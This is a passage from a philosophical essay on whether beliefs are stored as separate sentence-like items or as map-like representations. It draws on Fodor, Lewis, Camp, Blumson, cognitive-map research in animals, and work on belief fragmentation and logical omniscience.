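Edouard Machery and Nuhu Osman Attah object that this makes language-like structure too easy to find, if even mixing up two colours counts as evidence for it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that it depends on when the mix-up occurs. Someone who glimpses a blue square and a red circle may see a red square because her visual system combined the features wrongly, which would show nothing about format. Their evidence concerns features that people had already combined and stored. Those features could have turned out to be stored as a bundle, kept or lost together, as researchers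 originally thought.

This reply is convincing, and the findings bear on separability more directly than any of Fodor's arguments, because people lose one piece of information about a thing and keep another. A carrier without parts can also lose information selectively. A broken hologram of a map loses the street names and keeps the layout of the suburbs, but not the reverse. People, however, can forget the book's colour and remember its position, or remember the colour and forget the position, which is harder to explain if a single undivided record holds both.

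The result may not extend to beliefs. In *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022) suggest that different systems in one mind may use different languages of thought, and they say there is little evidence for operators such as "not" in perception. Vision could keep separate records of features while the system responsible for beliefs works differently.

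### Cups and hidden rewards

Inferring B from "A or B" and "not A" seems to require symbols for "or" and "not". Psychologists test for this inference, the disjunctive syllogism, by hiding a reward in one of two cups and showing that one cup is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children then choose the other cup. But Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that these animals and children may be choosing it without using "or", by thinking that there might be a reward in the first cup and that there might be one in the second, then dropping the first thought when they see that the first cup is empty.

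Mody and Carey's version (2016) has four cups in two pairs, with one sticker hidden in each pair. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must then contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance. A child who merely treats each cup as a "maybe" has three equal options left and should pick the certain one a third of the time. Two-and-a-half-year-olds, who pass the two-cup test, failed this one. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds passed, and the five-year-olds did best. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues gave a modified version to Griffin, an African grey parrot, who chose the certain cup on nearly every trial.

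Carey's commentary suggests that young children and baboons may instead imagine one definite hiding place for each reward and treat it as fact. They would then think that two cups held rewards, the certain one and one from the other pair, and choose the certain cup half of the time. Chance is only a third, so beating it does not show that they reason with "or". In a similar test with three cups, one alone and two in a pair, three-year-olds do choose the certain cup about half of the time.

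Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond that Griffin was right far more than half the time. They also cite a test by Stephanie Alderete and Fei Xu (2023) that relied less on memory. Three-year-olds had to choose between a gumball machine that might produce the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to, and they chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, chimpanzees could pull a rope for each of two boxes, one of which held food. They usually pulled both ropes when the boxes were opaque and only one when they could see inside, so they seem to keep two possibilities in mind at once.

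The best evidence here is from the parrot, but it comes from only one bird. The chimpanzee evidence is weaker, because keeping two possibilities in mind does not require a sentence with "or" in it. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, a mind could apply "or" to a pair of maps. The same entry, which cites work from as late as 2025, treats the age at which children acquire "not" as unsettled. Some researchers put it at 12 months or earlier, and others at 17 to 19 months.

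### From inner words to separate beliefs

Even if all of this evidence holds up and human thoughts have discrete inner words, it would not follow that people store their beliefs one by one, because none of the six properties is about whether they do.

The three towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show how beliefs can be sentence-like without being separate inner states. A person could store everything she believes about the towns' order in one long mental sentence that lists each order she has not ruled out. At first the sentence has six clauses joined by "or". She strikes out three when she learns that Alder is west of Birch, and one more when she learns that Alder is west of Cedar. The sentence then reads, "From west to east, the order is Alder, Birch, Cedar, or it is Alder, Cedar, Birch."

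She now believes both of the things she learned, but neither has a clause of its own. Each of the two remaining clauses gives a complete order, which she does not believe because she is undecided between them. To give up only her belief that Alder is west of Cedar, she would have to restore the clause (Cedar, Alder, Birch) and remove none. Yet the sentence has discrete names, a logical operator, and places that any name can fill. No real mind could work like this on a large scale, because ten towns have 3,628,800 possible orders. But the example shows that inner words do not guarantee separate beliefs.

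Separate beliefs do not require inner words. A lantern in a tower can signal that the British are approaching, although no part of the lantern stands for the British. A mind with one lantern for each belief could light or put out any of them without changing the others, so its beliefs would be fully separable but would have no systematicity.

The missing premise is that the mind stores what it takes to be true as separate records, each with the content of one belief, and can write, erase or consult one without altering the rest. The representational theory of thought comes close to this, since it requires that whenever a belief has an effect, there is a representation with exactly that belief's content. But the mind could compose that representation when needed from a store of another kind, as a traveller can read a distance off a map and then state it in a sentence.

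Fodor's arguments give this premise little support. Productivity and systematicity concern what people are able to think, including thoughts that they reject. The argument from inference requires the premises to be separate items while someone is reasoning with them, which may take only a few seconds. Antony adds the case of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot, because she doesn't know they are the same man. She must represent him in two ways, but two marks on one map would be enough.

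In *Representational structures only make their mark over time*, Aronowitz (2023) objects that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider too short a span of time. She uses the example of long-term memory. Many researchers think that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, stores something like a map. Recent work suggests that this map also includes information about the animal's goals. In rats, some cells that represent places fire more strongly when the rat faces its goal, and the pattern shifts when the goal changes. Aronowitz concludes that formats can blend, and that we can tell them apart only by watching how they respond to large changes. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the mind holds object files in visual working memory and uses them in processes that unfold over time. But visual working memory lasts for seconds, and most beliefs last much longer.

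Some of their other evidence is more relevant. Igor Utochkin and Brady (2020) report that people store different features of everyday objects independently in long-term memory too. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) told people that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and that if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude he was malicious. People who then saw the pentagon came to dislike him, even on a test designed to detect attitudes they might not report. When people were given a conditional but shown no shape afterwards, they formed no attitude, although the sentence had paired his name with a word like "malicious". They seem to have kept the conditional as a separate item until they learned whether its "if" clause was true.

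This is good evidence for separate storage, at least for the length of an experiment. We would also expect it on Ramsey's picture, in which a person has a map of particular facts and rules for extending it, including conditionals. People could store these rules one by one and still keep the facts on something like a map.

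## Whether maps have parts, and what they can express

If people keep particular facts on something like a map, then whether each fact is a separate belief depends on what parts a map has. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996), agree with Lewis that a map has no smallest unit that is true or false. They observe that someone could cut a map into many different jigsaw puzzles, and that there would be no reason to treat one puzzle's pieces, rather than another's, as the map's basic parts.

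Even so, they think a mind with inner maps would be as systematic as a mind with inner sentences. Anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy can also understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood, and people can understand any number of maps they have never seen. The facts that led Fodor to posit inner sentences therefore fit inner maps equally well.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson deny only that a map has smallest parts that are true or false, so their view is consistent with maps having the reusable parts that systematicity seems to require. The dot for Collingwood is reusable, but like the word "Collingwood", it is not true or false by itself. So a map could have parts that resemble words without having parts that resemble sentences, and only a part that resembles a sentence could be a belief.

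### Regions as names, colours as predicates

In *Mental Maps*, Blumson sets out Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi's 1999 theory of truth for simplified maps. Regions of the map work like names, each standing for a region of the world, and colours work like predicates, each standing for a property. The basic unit is the atomic map stage, the colouring of all and only the regions with one particular shade. An atomic stage is true if and only if the regions it colours stand for places that have the property its colour stands for, and the rest of the map stands for places that lack it. A whole map is true if and only if all its atomic stages are true.

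Suppose a map of an island has four regions, one for each quarter. Grey stands for mountains and blue for marsh, and no quarter can be both. The mapmaker colours the north-west and north-east grey and the south-west blue, and leaves the south-east blank. The grey stage is true if the two northern quarters are mountainous and the two southern ones are not. The blue stage is true if the south-west is marsh and the other three quarters are not. Together they leave one possibility open, in which the south-east is neither mountain nor marsh. Without clause (b), the map would leave three possibilities open, because the south-east could be mountain, marsh or neither.

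If someone rubs out the grey in the north-east, a map without clause (b) no longer carries any information about that quarter, and it leaves nine possibilities open. A map with clause (b) still leaves only one possibility open, but it is now one in which the north-east is neither mountainous nor marshy. A mind that stored its beliefs in a map with clause (b) could not stop believing that the north-east was mountainous without starting to believe that it wasn't.

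Clause (b) makes a large difference to separability. If only clause (a) holds, each coloured patch carries the content of one belief, and someone could add or remove the patch without disturbing the rest. The map would then be a list of simple statements laid out as a map. With clause (b), the grey patch in the north-west has no truth condition of its own, because the atomic stage consists of both grey patches, and that stage's truth also depends on the quarters that are not grey. Camp objects in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that this makes the basic unit too big, since people can ask whether the map is right about the north-west alone.

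### What a blank represents

Michael Rescorla thinks that clause (b) is correct and that colours are therefore not predicates. If a map of a mountain range has two grey areas with a gap between them, readers take the gap to represent a break in the mountains. Without clause (b), the map would be compatible with mountains there too. Predicates don't work this way, since "Snow is white" leaves open whether milk is white.

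Blumson would drop clause (b) and explain the gap as something the map merely suggests. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says Portugal is too mountainous, the other will infer that Spain is not, although the sentence does not mean that. Similarly, readers assume a cooperative mapmaker would have coloured the gap grey if it were mountainous.

Rescorla had considered this reply and rejected it. Suppose the mapmaker cuts out the blank area. Without clause (b), the cut and uncut maps are true in exactly the same circumstances, so Rescorla thinks they should suggest the same things. But only the uncut map suggests a break in the mountains. Blumson answers that two representations can be true in the same circumstances and still suggest different things. For example, someone who says "Portugal is too mountainous and Australia is Australia" may suggest that Australia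 is not too mountainous, although the added words are trivially true.

Camp observes that readers' expectations about blanks vary with the kind of map. They are strong for published maps used for general navigation. But if someone sketches the route to a party and marks a petrol station just before a crucial turn, nobody concludes that there are no other petrol stations on the way. This favours Blumson's explanation, at least for maps on paper, because clause (b) would have to hold for some maps and not for others.

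The explanation doesn't carry over to maps in the head, since no cooperative mapmaker draws them for a reader. What a blank on a mental map represents would have to depend on how the rest of the mind uses it. An animal that runs straight across unmarked ground is treating the blank as an absence of obstacles, while one that slows down and looks around is treating it as a gap in what it knows. The same animal might do both, for example if it assumes that unmarked ground has no walls but not that it has no predators. Its map would then divide into separate patches for predators but not for walls.

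### Parts that recur

Blumson aims to show that inner maps are not an alternative to the language of thought, because maps and languages have the same kind of structure. He begins with Lewis's test. Maps pass it, because the lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere, which is part of what the whole map represents. The French flag also passes, because its three coloured parts stand for liberty, equality and fraternity, but understanding it doesn't help anyone understand other flags. Blumson concludes that the test neither distinguishes maps from language nor explains systematicity.

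This is a fair criticism of the test as a definition of what is language-like, but it doesn't affect Lewis's use of the test. Blumson counts a hemisphere as a part of what the map represents. Lewis wanted a part whose whole content is one belief, and the lower half of a world map contains far more than that. Blumson's paper is explicitly about only systematicity and productivity, so Lewis could accept its conclusion and still call "beliefs" a bogus plural.

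Fodor suggested a stronger condition, that the parts be "transportable", meaning that the same part can occur in many representations. Maps meet this condition too. The map of Sydney is part of the map of New South Wales, of Australia and of the world, and a mapmaker could mistakenly put it in the middle of Asia.

Transportable parts are not enough for productivity, which Blumson, like Fodor, explains by recursion, the repeated application of a rule to its own results. Blumson's example in maps is contour lines, which join points of equal height. Suppose a hill appears as seven concentric circles at intervals of 20 m, and a label gives the innermost circle a height of 500 m. If h(n) is the height of the nth circle from the centre, two rules give the height of every circle:

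h(1) = 500 m

h(n + 1) = h(n) − 20 m

The seventh circle stands for 380 m, and a reader who knows the rules could also interpret a hill with twenty circles. (A further rule has to distinguish hills from hollows.)

The example is convincing as a case of recursion, but the same recursion makes the map harder to divide into separate beliefs. If someone erases the third circle, the old fourth circle becomes the third and stands for 460 m instead of 440 m. Every circle outside it also stands for a height 20 m greater than before. Deleting "daughter's" from "John's daughter's daughter" also changes whom the sentence is about, but it doesn't change the meaning of the other sentences on the page.

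Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's jigsaw raises a difficulty for Blumson. If a rule explains what a map represents in terms of its halves, and its halves in terms of quarters, the explanation never reaches a smallest piece to start from. He replies that the rules can start from medium-sized parts, as the contour rules start from whole lines. He accepts that such rules don't cover anything smaller, such as a short arc of a contour line, so what the small parts represent needs a different explanation. He also accepts that recursion explains only some of the productivity of maps, because a scale can make maps productive without recursion. With two icons, a mapmaker can draw a different map for every distance between them by applying one rule once.

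Any way of dividing a map may also seem arbitrary. Casati and Varzi ask whether an evenly coloured region consists of its left and right halves or of its top and bottom halves. Blumson answers with an example from Gareth Evans, a language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. Its speakers might have twenty separate abilities, one for each word, or a hundred, one for each sentence. We could find out which by seeing what they learn and forget independently. If a speaker who forgets one name loses ten sentences at once, names are real parts of the language as she understands it. Likewise, the real parts of a map are those for which its readers have separate abilities.

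Evans's standard suits the question about beliefs better than tearing paper does, because it distinguishes parts by what a person can gain or lose independently, wherever in the brain the carriers may be. But Blumson applies it to people's ability to interpret marks, and the resulting parts are like words. To find out whether someone has separate beliefs, we would have to apply it to the beliefs themselves.

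### A different way of combining

Camp agrees that many maps are systematic and productive, and that rules determine what a whole map represents from its marks and their positions. She denies that this makes maps language-like, because the rules are of a different kind. Predication in a sentence means little more than that the predicate applies to the subject, so it can combine nearly any property with nearly any thing. Placing a mark on a map always means that something is at a certain place. Camp compares maps with family trees, in which a branching line always means descent and so can't be used to represent that two cousins dislike each other. Maps also have almost no hierarchical structure, whereas sentences can contain clauses within clauses to any depth.

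Blumson thinks it is irrelevant that maps resemble what they represent. Resemblance may explain why people find maps useful, but a population could follow the same rules purely by convention. That seems right, but it does not refute Camp's main point, because under those rules a map could still represent only where things are.

She also argues that a map is more than a set of statements joined by "and". Pratt (1993) had analysed maps as sets of pairs of a symbol and a location. In the example of the three towns, the pairs would be Alder at (0, 0), Birch at (10, 0) and Cedar at (20, 0), with distances in kilometres. A reader has to work out the distances between the towns from this list but can see them directly on a map, which some theorists call a "free ride". In support of the contrast, Camp points out that moving one dot changes its distances from all the others at once, whereas someone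 who alters one sentence may fail to alter others that depend on it.

Her contrast works best against a list of distances, such as "Birch is 10 km from Alder". In a list of coordinates, each town appears only once, so changing Birch's entry doesn't make any other entry out of date. Camp allows that a structure in a computer or a brain can be a map without being laid out in space, as long as operations on its elements automatically produce the right changes. By that standard, a list of coordinates may be a kind of map.

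If so, some maps do have parts that carry single propositions. The entry "Birch at (10, 0)" means that Birch is at a certain place, whatever the other entries are, and someone could delete that entry alone. A dot on a paper map with a grid works the same way. The sketch map of the three towns had no grid, which is why a lone dot on it represented so little. Camp gives another example without a grid, a plan of the estate she would build if she won the lottery. It shows where the pond, the gardens and the tower are relative to one another, but has no site or scale. Many places could satisfy such a plan, and each mark has a location only in relation to the others.

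A gridded map is therefore separable, but its parts don't match the beliefs people usually ascribe, such as that the chemist is next to the bank or that Birch is east of Alder. These beliefs are about relations between two things, which no single dot or entry represents.

### "Not", "or" and "if"

Rescorla also denies that maps have logical form. Blumson replies that on Casati and Varzi's theory they have some. A map is true if and only if all its atomic stages are, so it works like a conjunction and entails each of its stages. A wholly blank map has no stages, so nothing can make it false, and like a tautology it conveys no information. (The theory has an odd consequence here. A blank map of the island leaves everything open, but one grey patch in the north-west is enough to rule out mountains in the other three quarters.)

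The maps lack negation and disjunction, except that clause (b) treats an uncoloured quarter as not mountainous. But then a blank can't also mean that nobody knows. A mapmaker could avoid this with three marks, for mountainous, not mountainous and unknown. If only mountains matter, the four quarters can be mountainous or not in 16 ways. A total belief state might leave open any of the 65,536 sets of these possibilities (2¹⁶), including the empty set. With three marks, the mapmaker can draw only 81 maps (3⁴), each expressing one set, so she can't express the rest.

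One of the missing sets belongs to an explorer who has learned that at least one of the two northern quarters is mountainous, but not which. On a map of this kind, she can show this only by marking a particular quarter as mountainous, and then she claims more than she has learned. If she marks both as unknown, she loses what she has learned.

Camp, who had asked in *Thinking with maps* (2007) whether thought could occur in maps, suggests using stripes or flashing lights to mean "or", and a solid colour for the "if" part of a conditional, with stripes for the rest. The explorer could put grey stripes on both northern quarters to show that at least one is mountainous. But if she then learns that at least one of the southern quarters is mountainous too, and uses the same stripes, a reader could pair the four striped quarters in three ways. She therefore needs a new pattern for each disjunction.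 Clause (b) must also not apply to striped quarters, or the map would represent them as not mountainous.

Blumson looks instead to a system of diagrams that Charles Sanders Peirce devised. Placing two statements side by side asserts both, and drawing a circle round a statement denies it. "P or Q" becomes a circle round P and a circle round Q, with a larger circle round both, because "P or Q" denies that both are false. "If P, then Q" becomes a circle round both P and a circled Q. Logicians can define every other connective of this sort from "and" and "not", so the system can express them all.

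Peirce's diagrams show that a pictorial system can have a full set of connectives. His method is harder to apply to maps, because a mark's position on a map already represents where something is, so a mapmaker can't move two marks together to circle them. She could copy each piece of the map to a separate sheet and circle the copies. But the copies would then function like sentences, and each would be a separate item that she could add or discard.

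A mind could also express "or" without new markers by keeping several maps. In *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009), Rescorla describes robots that navigate in roughly this way, using maps whose structure is geometric rather than logical. The robot assigns a probability to each map and adjusts the probabilities as it gathers evidence. For example, it might start with two maps of the island, one with a mountain in the north-west and the other with a mountain in the north-east, and give each a probability of 0.5. If a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time then indicates a mountain in the north-west, the robot should give the first map a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The two probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the reading, so the robot always treats it as certain that there is a mountain in one quarter or the other, although it has no symbol for "or".

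Blumson objects that the robots can believe disjunctions only because they assign probabilities to maps, and that a robot could assign probabilities to sentences just as well. This weakens the robots as evidence against inner sentences. They still show how something could believe a disjunction without having any part that carries it, since the robot doesn't fully believe either map and the disjunction is only what the two have in common. The number of maps grows quickly, which was also the problem with the long mental sentence that listed every order of the towns. With 20 regions that might or might not be mountainous, there are 1,048,576 maps, and a real system could keep only the most likely ones.

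Someone who thinks that beliefs are map-like can make the maps more expressive by adding special markers, but these bring back separate items, because the explorer could erase one pattern of stripes and lose one disjunction. Using many maps instead avoids separate items, but the number of maps quickly becomes unmanageable.

### Beliefs that have no place on a map

General beliefs are also hard to represent on a map. In Camp's example, a map cannot represent merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because it must also show where that person is, at least in relation to other things. To represent that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, a mapmaker would have to mark each person in a red shirt and rely on readers to assume there are no others. Ramsey's view, that general beliefs are habits of adding to the map, accounts for them better than any map could.

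Beliefs about beliefs are even harder to map. Suppose Sanjay believes that Ani believes that Alder is west of Birch. He can mark where Ani is, but her belief isn't at any place on the map. He might attach a small inset map to her mark to show the towns as she takes them to be. Maps can contain other maps. Camp mentions a computer map of a city on which the icons for buildings open into maps of their interiors. But a map of an interior is meant to be true of the building, while Ani's inset must not count as a claim about the towns, since Sanjay may think she is mistaken. The inset's frame would have to mean "Ani believes that", and that meaning has nothing to do with location.

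The inset also represents too much, because it must put the towns in a definite order, and Ani may be undecided about Cedar. Sanjay could replace it with a stack of insets, one for each order that she leaves open. But seven of her possible total belief states include the belief that Alder is west of Birch, and he may not know which of them she is in. He would need seven stacks to represent what a sentence expresses in a few words.

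Course notes from the University of Hong Kong list logic, mathematics and unobservable objects as further difficulties for the map theory. Some of these difficulties may be less serious than they look, since people often lay out non-spatial things in space. A mapmaker could, for example, place numbers along a line and colour the primes. But to show that there is no largest prime, she would need an infinite line, and Ramsey's point was that nobody could take in an infinite map.

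Maps therefore can't be the only format of human belief unless something else supplies the general, logical and psychological beliefs. A mind could still use maps for particular facts about where things are, which make up much of what people and animals need to know.

### Cognitive maps in animals

Psychologists and neuroscientists often mean the word "map" more literally than Lewis did. Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk, in *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps*, trace the idea to experiments by Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats have a "cognitive map" of a maze. His rats learned shortcuts, which they could not have done merely by associating each place with a response. They also learned routes by exploring when they were not hungry and received no reward.

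John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the hippocampus stores such a map. O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky had reported place cells there in 1971, each of which fires most when the animal is in a particular spot. In a neighbouring region, researchers later found grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced locations.

The experiments with well-fed rats give the best reason for comparing cognitive maps with beliefs. If a rat learns the layout of a maze when it wants nothing there, its record of the layout seems independent of any particular desire and available for whatever it wants later. According to folk psychology, beliefs have both of these features.

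Researchers disagree about how literally to take the word "map". According to *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, the term has at least three meanings, and on the weakest of them any mechanism involved in spatial navigation counts as a cognitive map. It also notes that not everyone accepts that rats use such maps to find their way. Guest and Martin argue that the theory may tacitly assume a homunculus, a little person in the skull who reads the map. This objection is serious if the theory never explains how the map affects behaviour, but it also applies to a theory of inner sentences.

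Even if cognitive maps are real, their format affects whether they have separable parts. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* describes a proposal that cognitive maps are topological, meaning that they record which places are connected but not how the places are arranged in space. A brain could store such a map as a list of links and lose one link while keeping the others. A map of distances and directions would be harder to divide. The study finds that people use a mixture of strategies, some based on the direction and distance to the goal and others on the transitions between places. A person's knowledge of one town may therefore be only partly separable.

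Kryven (2025), in *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, proposes that people who know a regular environment store a short program that can generate its layout, rather than anything like a drawn map. Someone who knows a hotel with ten identical floors might store one floor plan and an instruction to repeat it ten times. In a behavioural experiment, people navigating structured spaces planned in modules, as the theory predicts. A model built on the theory used much less memory than planning methods that don't use the structure, and it predicted people's behaviour better.

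A program is language-like, but the hotel guest's beliefs would not be separate. She believes that the ice machine on the seventh floor is beside the lift, yet she has no stored item for that floor. If she changed the machine's position in her floor plan, her beliefs about all ten floors would change. To change her mind about only one floor, she would have to add an exception, which would be a separate item.

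Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that cognitive maps are unlike beliefs. They regard beliefs and desires as conceptual states and cognitive maps as probably non-conceptual, because the two seem to be structured differently. Roughly, a state is non-conceptual if a creature can be in it without having the concepts we would use to describe what it represents. A rat might represent the way to some food without having the concepts of north or a metre.

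If they are right, place cells and grid cells are not direct evidence that beliefs are map-like. But the argument depends on a view of how beliefs are structured, and Lewis would ask what supports that view. A person's knowledge of her own neighbourhood has the functional role of belief. It can be false, she revises it when she hears that a bridge has closed, and it guides her to whatever she wants. If a cognitive map carries this knowledge, then some beliefs are map-like, whether or not their content is conceptual. Alternatively, her brain may have to convert information from the map into another format before she can reason with it or tell anyone about it. In that case her beliefs could be separate items, and the map would be one of their sources.

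## Revising beliefs, and holding inconsistent ones

If a person's beliefs are separate sentences, she can correct one and leave the others as they were, whereas if they are all aspects of one map, a single correction changes many of them together. So the way people change their minds is evidence about which format their beliefs take. *Sentence-Like vs. Map-Like Representations* (Schwitzgebel, 2006) compares the two formats with an example. Sam believes that a mountain peak is 10 km north of a river and 10 km south of the coast, and that an oasis is 5 km due east of the peak. Then he learns that the peak is 15 km north of the river and 5 km south of the coast.

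### Moving the peak

Suppose the river runs due east, and Sam's map gives positions in kilometres east and north of a point on the river. The peak starts at (0, 10) and the oasis at (5, 10). Sam moves the peak to (0, 15) and changes nothing else. The oasis is now 5 km east and 5 km south of the peak, so it lies √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 km, to the southeast. Sam didn't have to work this out for his map to represent it. The peak's position relative to every other place on the map has also changed, without any further edits.

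With a list, Sam can rewrite the sentences about the river and the coast without changing the one that puts the oasis 5 km due east of the peak. If another sentence puts the oasis 10 km north of the river, his list is now inconsistent, because anything due east of the peak must be 15 km north of the river. A longer list needs more corrections, since ten places have 45 distances between them and moving one place can change nine.

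People often revise their beliefs as if they were updating a map. Schwitzgebel gives the example of learning that Gary has replaced Georgia as chair. He then knows, with no noticeable effort, that Gary will run the meetings and sign the forms, and that Georgia will be back in her regular office. But he might still go to the chair's office to look for Georgia, just as Sam might walk due east from the peak to look for the oasis. These lapses are easy to explain if beliefs are stored as separate sentences, because each sentence stays the same until someone changes it. They are puzzling if beliefs form a single map, because Sam can't move the peak on a map without changing its direction from the oasis.

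Schwitzgebel leaves open which view is better. The effortless cases are probably the weaker evidence, because Sam's list could consist of coordinates instead of distances, in which case he would change one entry and calculate a distance only when he wanted it. Someone who stores "Gary is the chair" and "the chair signs the forms" can likewise infer who signs the forms when she has a form in her hand. What feels like many beliefs changing at once may be one change followed by quick inferences when they are needed. The experiments on whether penguins fly suggest that people can detect logical relations without trying, so a lack of noticeable effort doesn't rule out inference.

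Automatic updating can also be wrong. Suppose Sam's only evidence about the oasis came from a guide who had walked 5 km due east from the peak to reach it. If the peak is further north than Sam thought, so is the oasis, and he should move both on his map. The map doesn't show that he should, because it records where the oasis is but not how he found out. If he had stored the guide's sentence instead, he would not have needed to change it.

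### Fewer than a hundred planets

Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Defenders of stored sentences need implicit beliefs to account for this, but defenders of maps don't, because a diagram with exactly eight planets on it already rules out every higher number.

The map also settles many questions that its owner has never considered. If Sam knows where ten places are, his map settles which three of them form the triangle with the largest area. Sam has never compared the 120 possible triangles, so it seems wrong to say that he already believes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the map view may generate too many beliefs and the sentence view too few.

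A defender of maps could reply that Sam believes only what he can read off the map quickly. This is much like what defenders of sentences say about implicit beliefs, and just as vague. Defenders of both views have to explain which consequences a person can use, and when.

Philosophers call the extreme version of this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. If the content of an agent's total belief state is a single set B of open possibilities, she believes P when B ⊆ P. She then believes everything that any of her beliefs entails, because if B ⊆ P and P entails Q (P ⊆ Q), then B ⊆ Q. She also believes whatever her beliefs jointly entail, because if B lies within both P and Q, it lies within P ∩ Q.

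Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, illustrate the problem with a story about Dr Watson. Moriarty has set him a difficult logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It is obviously reasonable for him to look. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it represents Watson as already certain of the answer, with nothing to gain from the small effort of looking.

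A natural remedy is to require people to respect only obvious entailments, such as the one from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work. A hard proof may consist of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. If q is Watson's degree of confidence, respecting each step means that

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

Watson must then be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the first sentence, however long the proof is. Elga and Rayo respond by dropping the assumption that he has only one set of degrees of belief at a time.

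### Two pictures of Princeton

Lewis had already made a similar proposal about inconsistent beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three claims can't all be true. Lewis believed each of them, but said he had never believed all three joined by "and".

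He explained that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and that different ones came into action in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east-west, in the other the railway ran north-south, and in both they were parallel. He counted something as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. If the two fragments leave open the sets of possibilities B₁ and B₂, then he believed P when B₁ ⊆ P or B₂ ⊆ P. Each of the three claims meets this condition, but their conjunction does not, because neither fragment includes both the first claim and the second.

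On this account, Lewis could safely reason from one premise, since it came from a single fragment. But if he combined premises from different fragments, his conclusion might not be true according to either. When he put the fragments together, he immediately came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the track when he is on the train. The man acts on one consistent picture in some situations and on another in the rest. Egan argues that we can't explain this by giving him one inconsistent set of beliefs that guides everything he does. It is hard to say how anyone would act on the belief that a town is geometrically impossible, and this man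 doesn't choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries.

This is convincing against a list that someone uses all at once. But a defender of stored sentences can say that the man consults one sentence on the street and a different one on the train. He would then store an ordinary list but use only part of it at a time. Lewis left open whether the fragmentation was due to how he stored his beliefs or how he used them.

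Defenders of maps have a greater need for fragments, because a single map can hardly be inconsistent. Ramsey had described a belief as a map by which we steer. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, suggests replacing the single map with an atlas, from which we select a map for the occasion. An atlas also allows for people failing to update some of their beliefs when they learn something new. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when the power went out, so the friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. Egan suggests that the friend had updated the fragment that dealt with the television but not the one that dealt with the computer. If people updated every fragment whenever they learned something, the fragments would become more and more alike, and it would be a mystery how people came to have them.

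### Information that is available only for some purposes

Stalnaker developed the idea of fragments in *Inquiry* (1984). He proposed that each of a person's actions may be rational in light of some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such a person with an "access table". Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information the person can use in it.

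For example, Jack has a neighbour he seldom sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles to answer. If we say simply that he believes the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. An access table has a row for each question, so it can record that he answers the first easily but struggles with the second. Elga and Rayo compare Jack's memory to a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number.

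To describe someone with inconsistent beliefs, we need to say which information they use in which situation. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless man. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, so that description doesn't distinguish them, but their access tables do. A person can also use two fragments at once. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a student called Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

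Access tables also give the right result for Watson. Each row contains a coherent set of probabilities, and Watson should do whatever has the highest expected utility on the row for his present situation. As his attention shifts, he moves to new rows, where further obvious consequences become available. He might eventually solve Moriarty's problem this way, but not in a few seconds, so he should read the note.

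Yalcin's account divides beliefs by the questions they answer. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal explain in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that belief then relates a person to a question and an answer, not just to a proposition. A question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. In the example of the three towns, "Is Alder west of Birch?" divides the six orders into two groups of three, and "Is Birch west of Cedar?" divides them into two different groups of three. Someone could answer yes to both without having a view on whether Alder is west of Cedar, because each of these groups includes some orders in which it is and some in which it isn't. She would form a view when she considered a question that divided the orders more finely.

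Kipper and colleagues argue that this approach solves some problems of logical omniscience but has very similar problems of its own. In *Idle Questions*, Kipper (2024) makes the same objection to Daniel Hoek's version, in which a belief state is a web of questions and answers.

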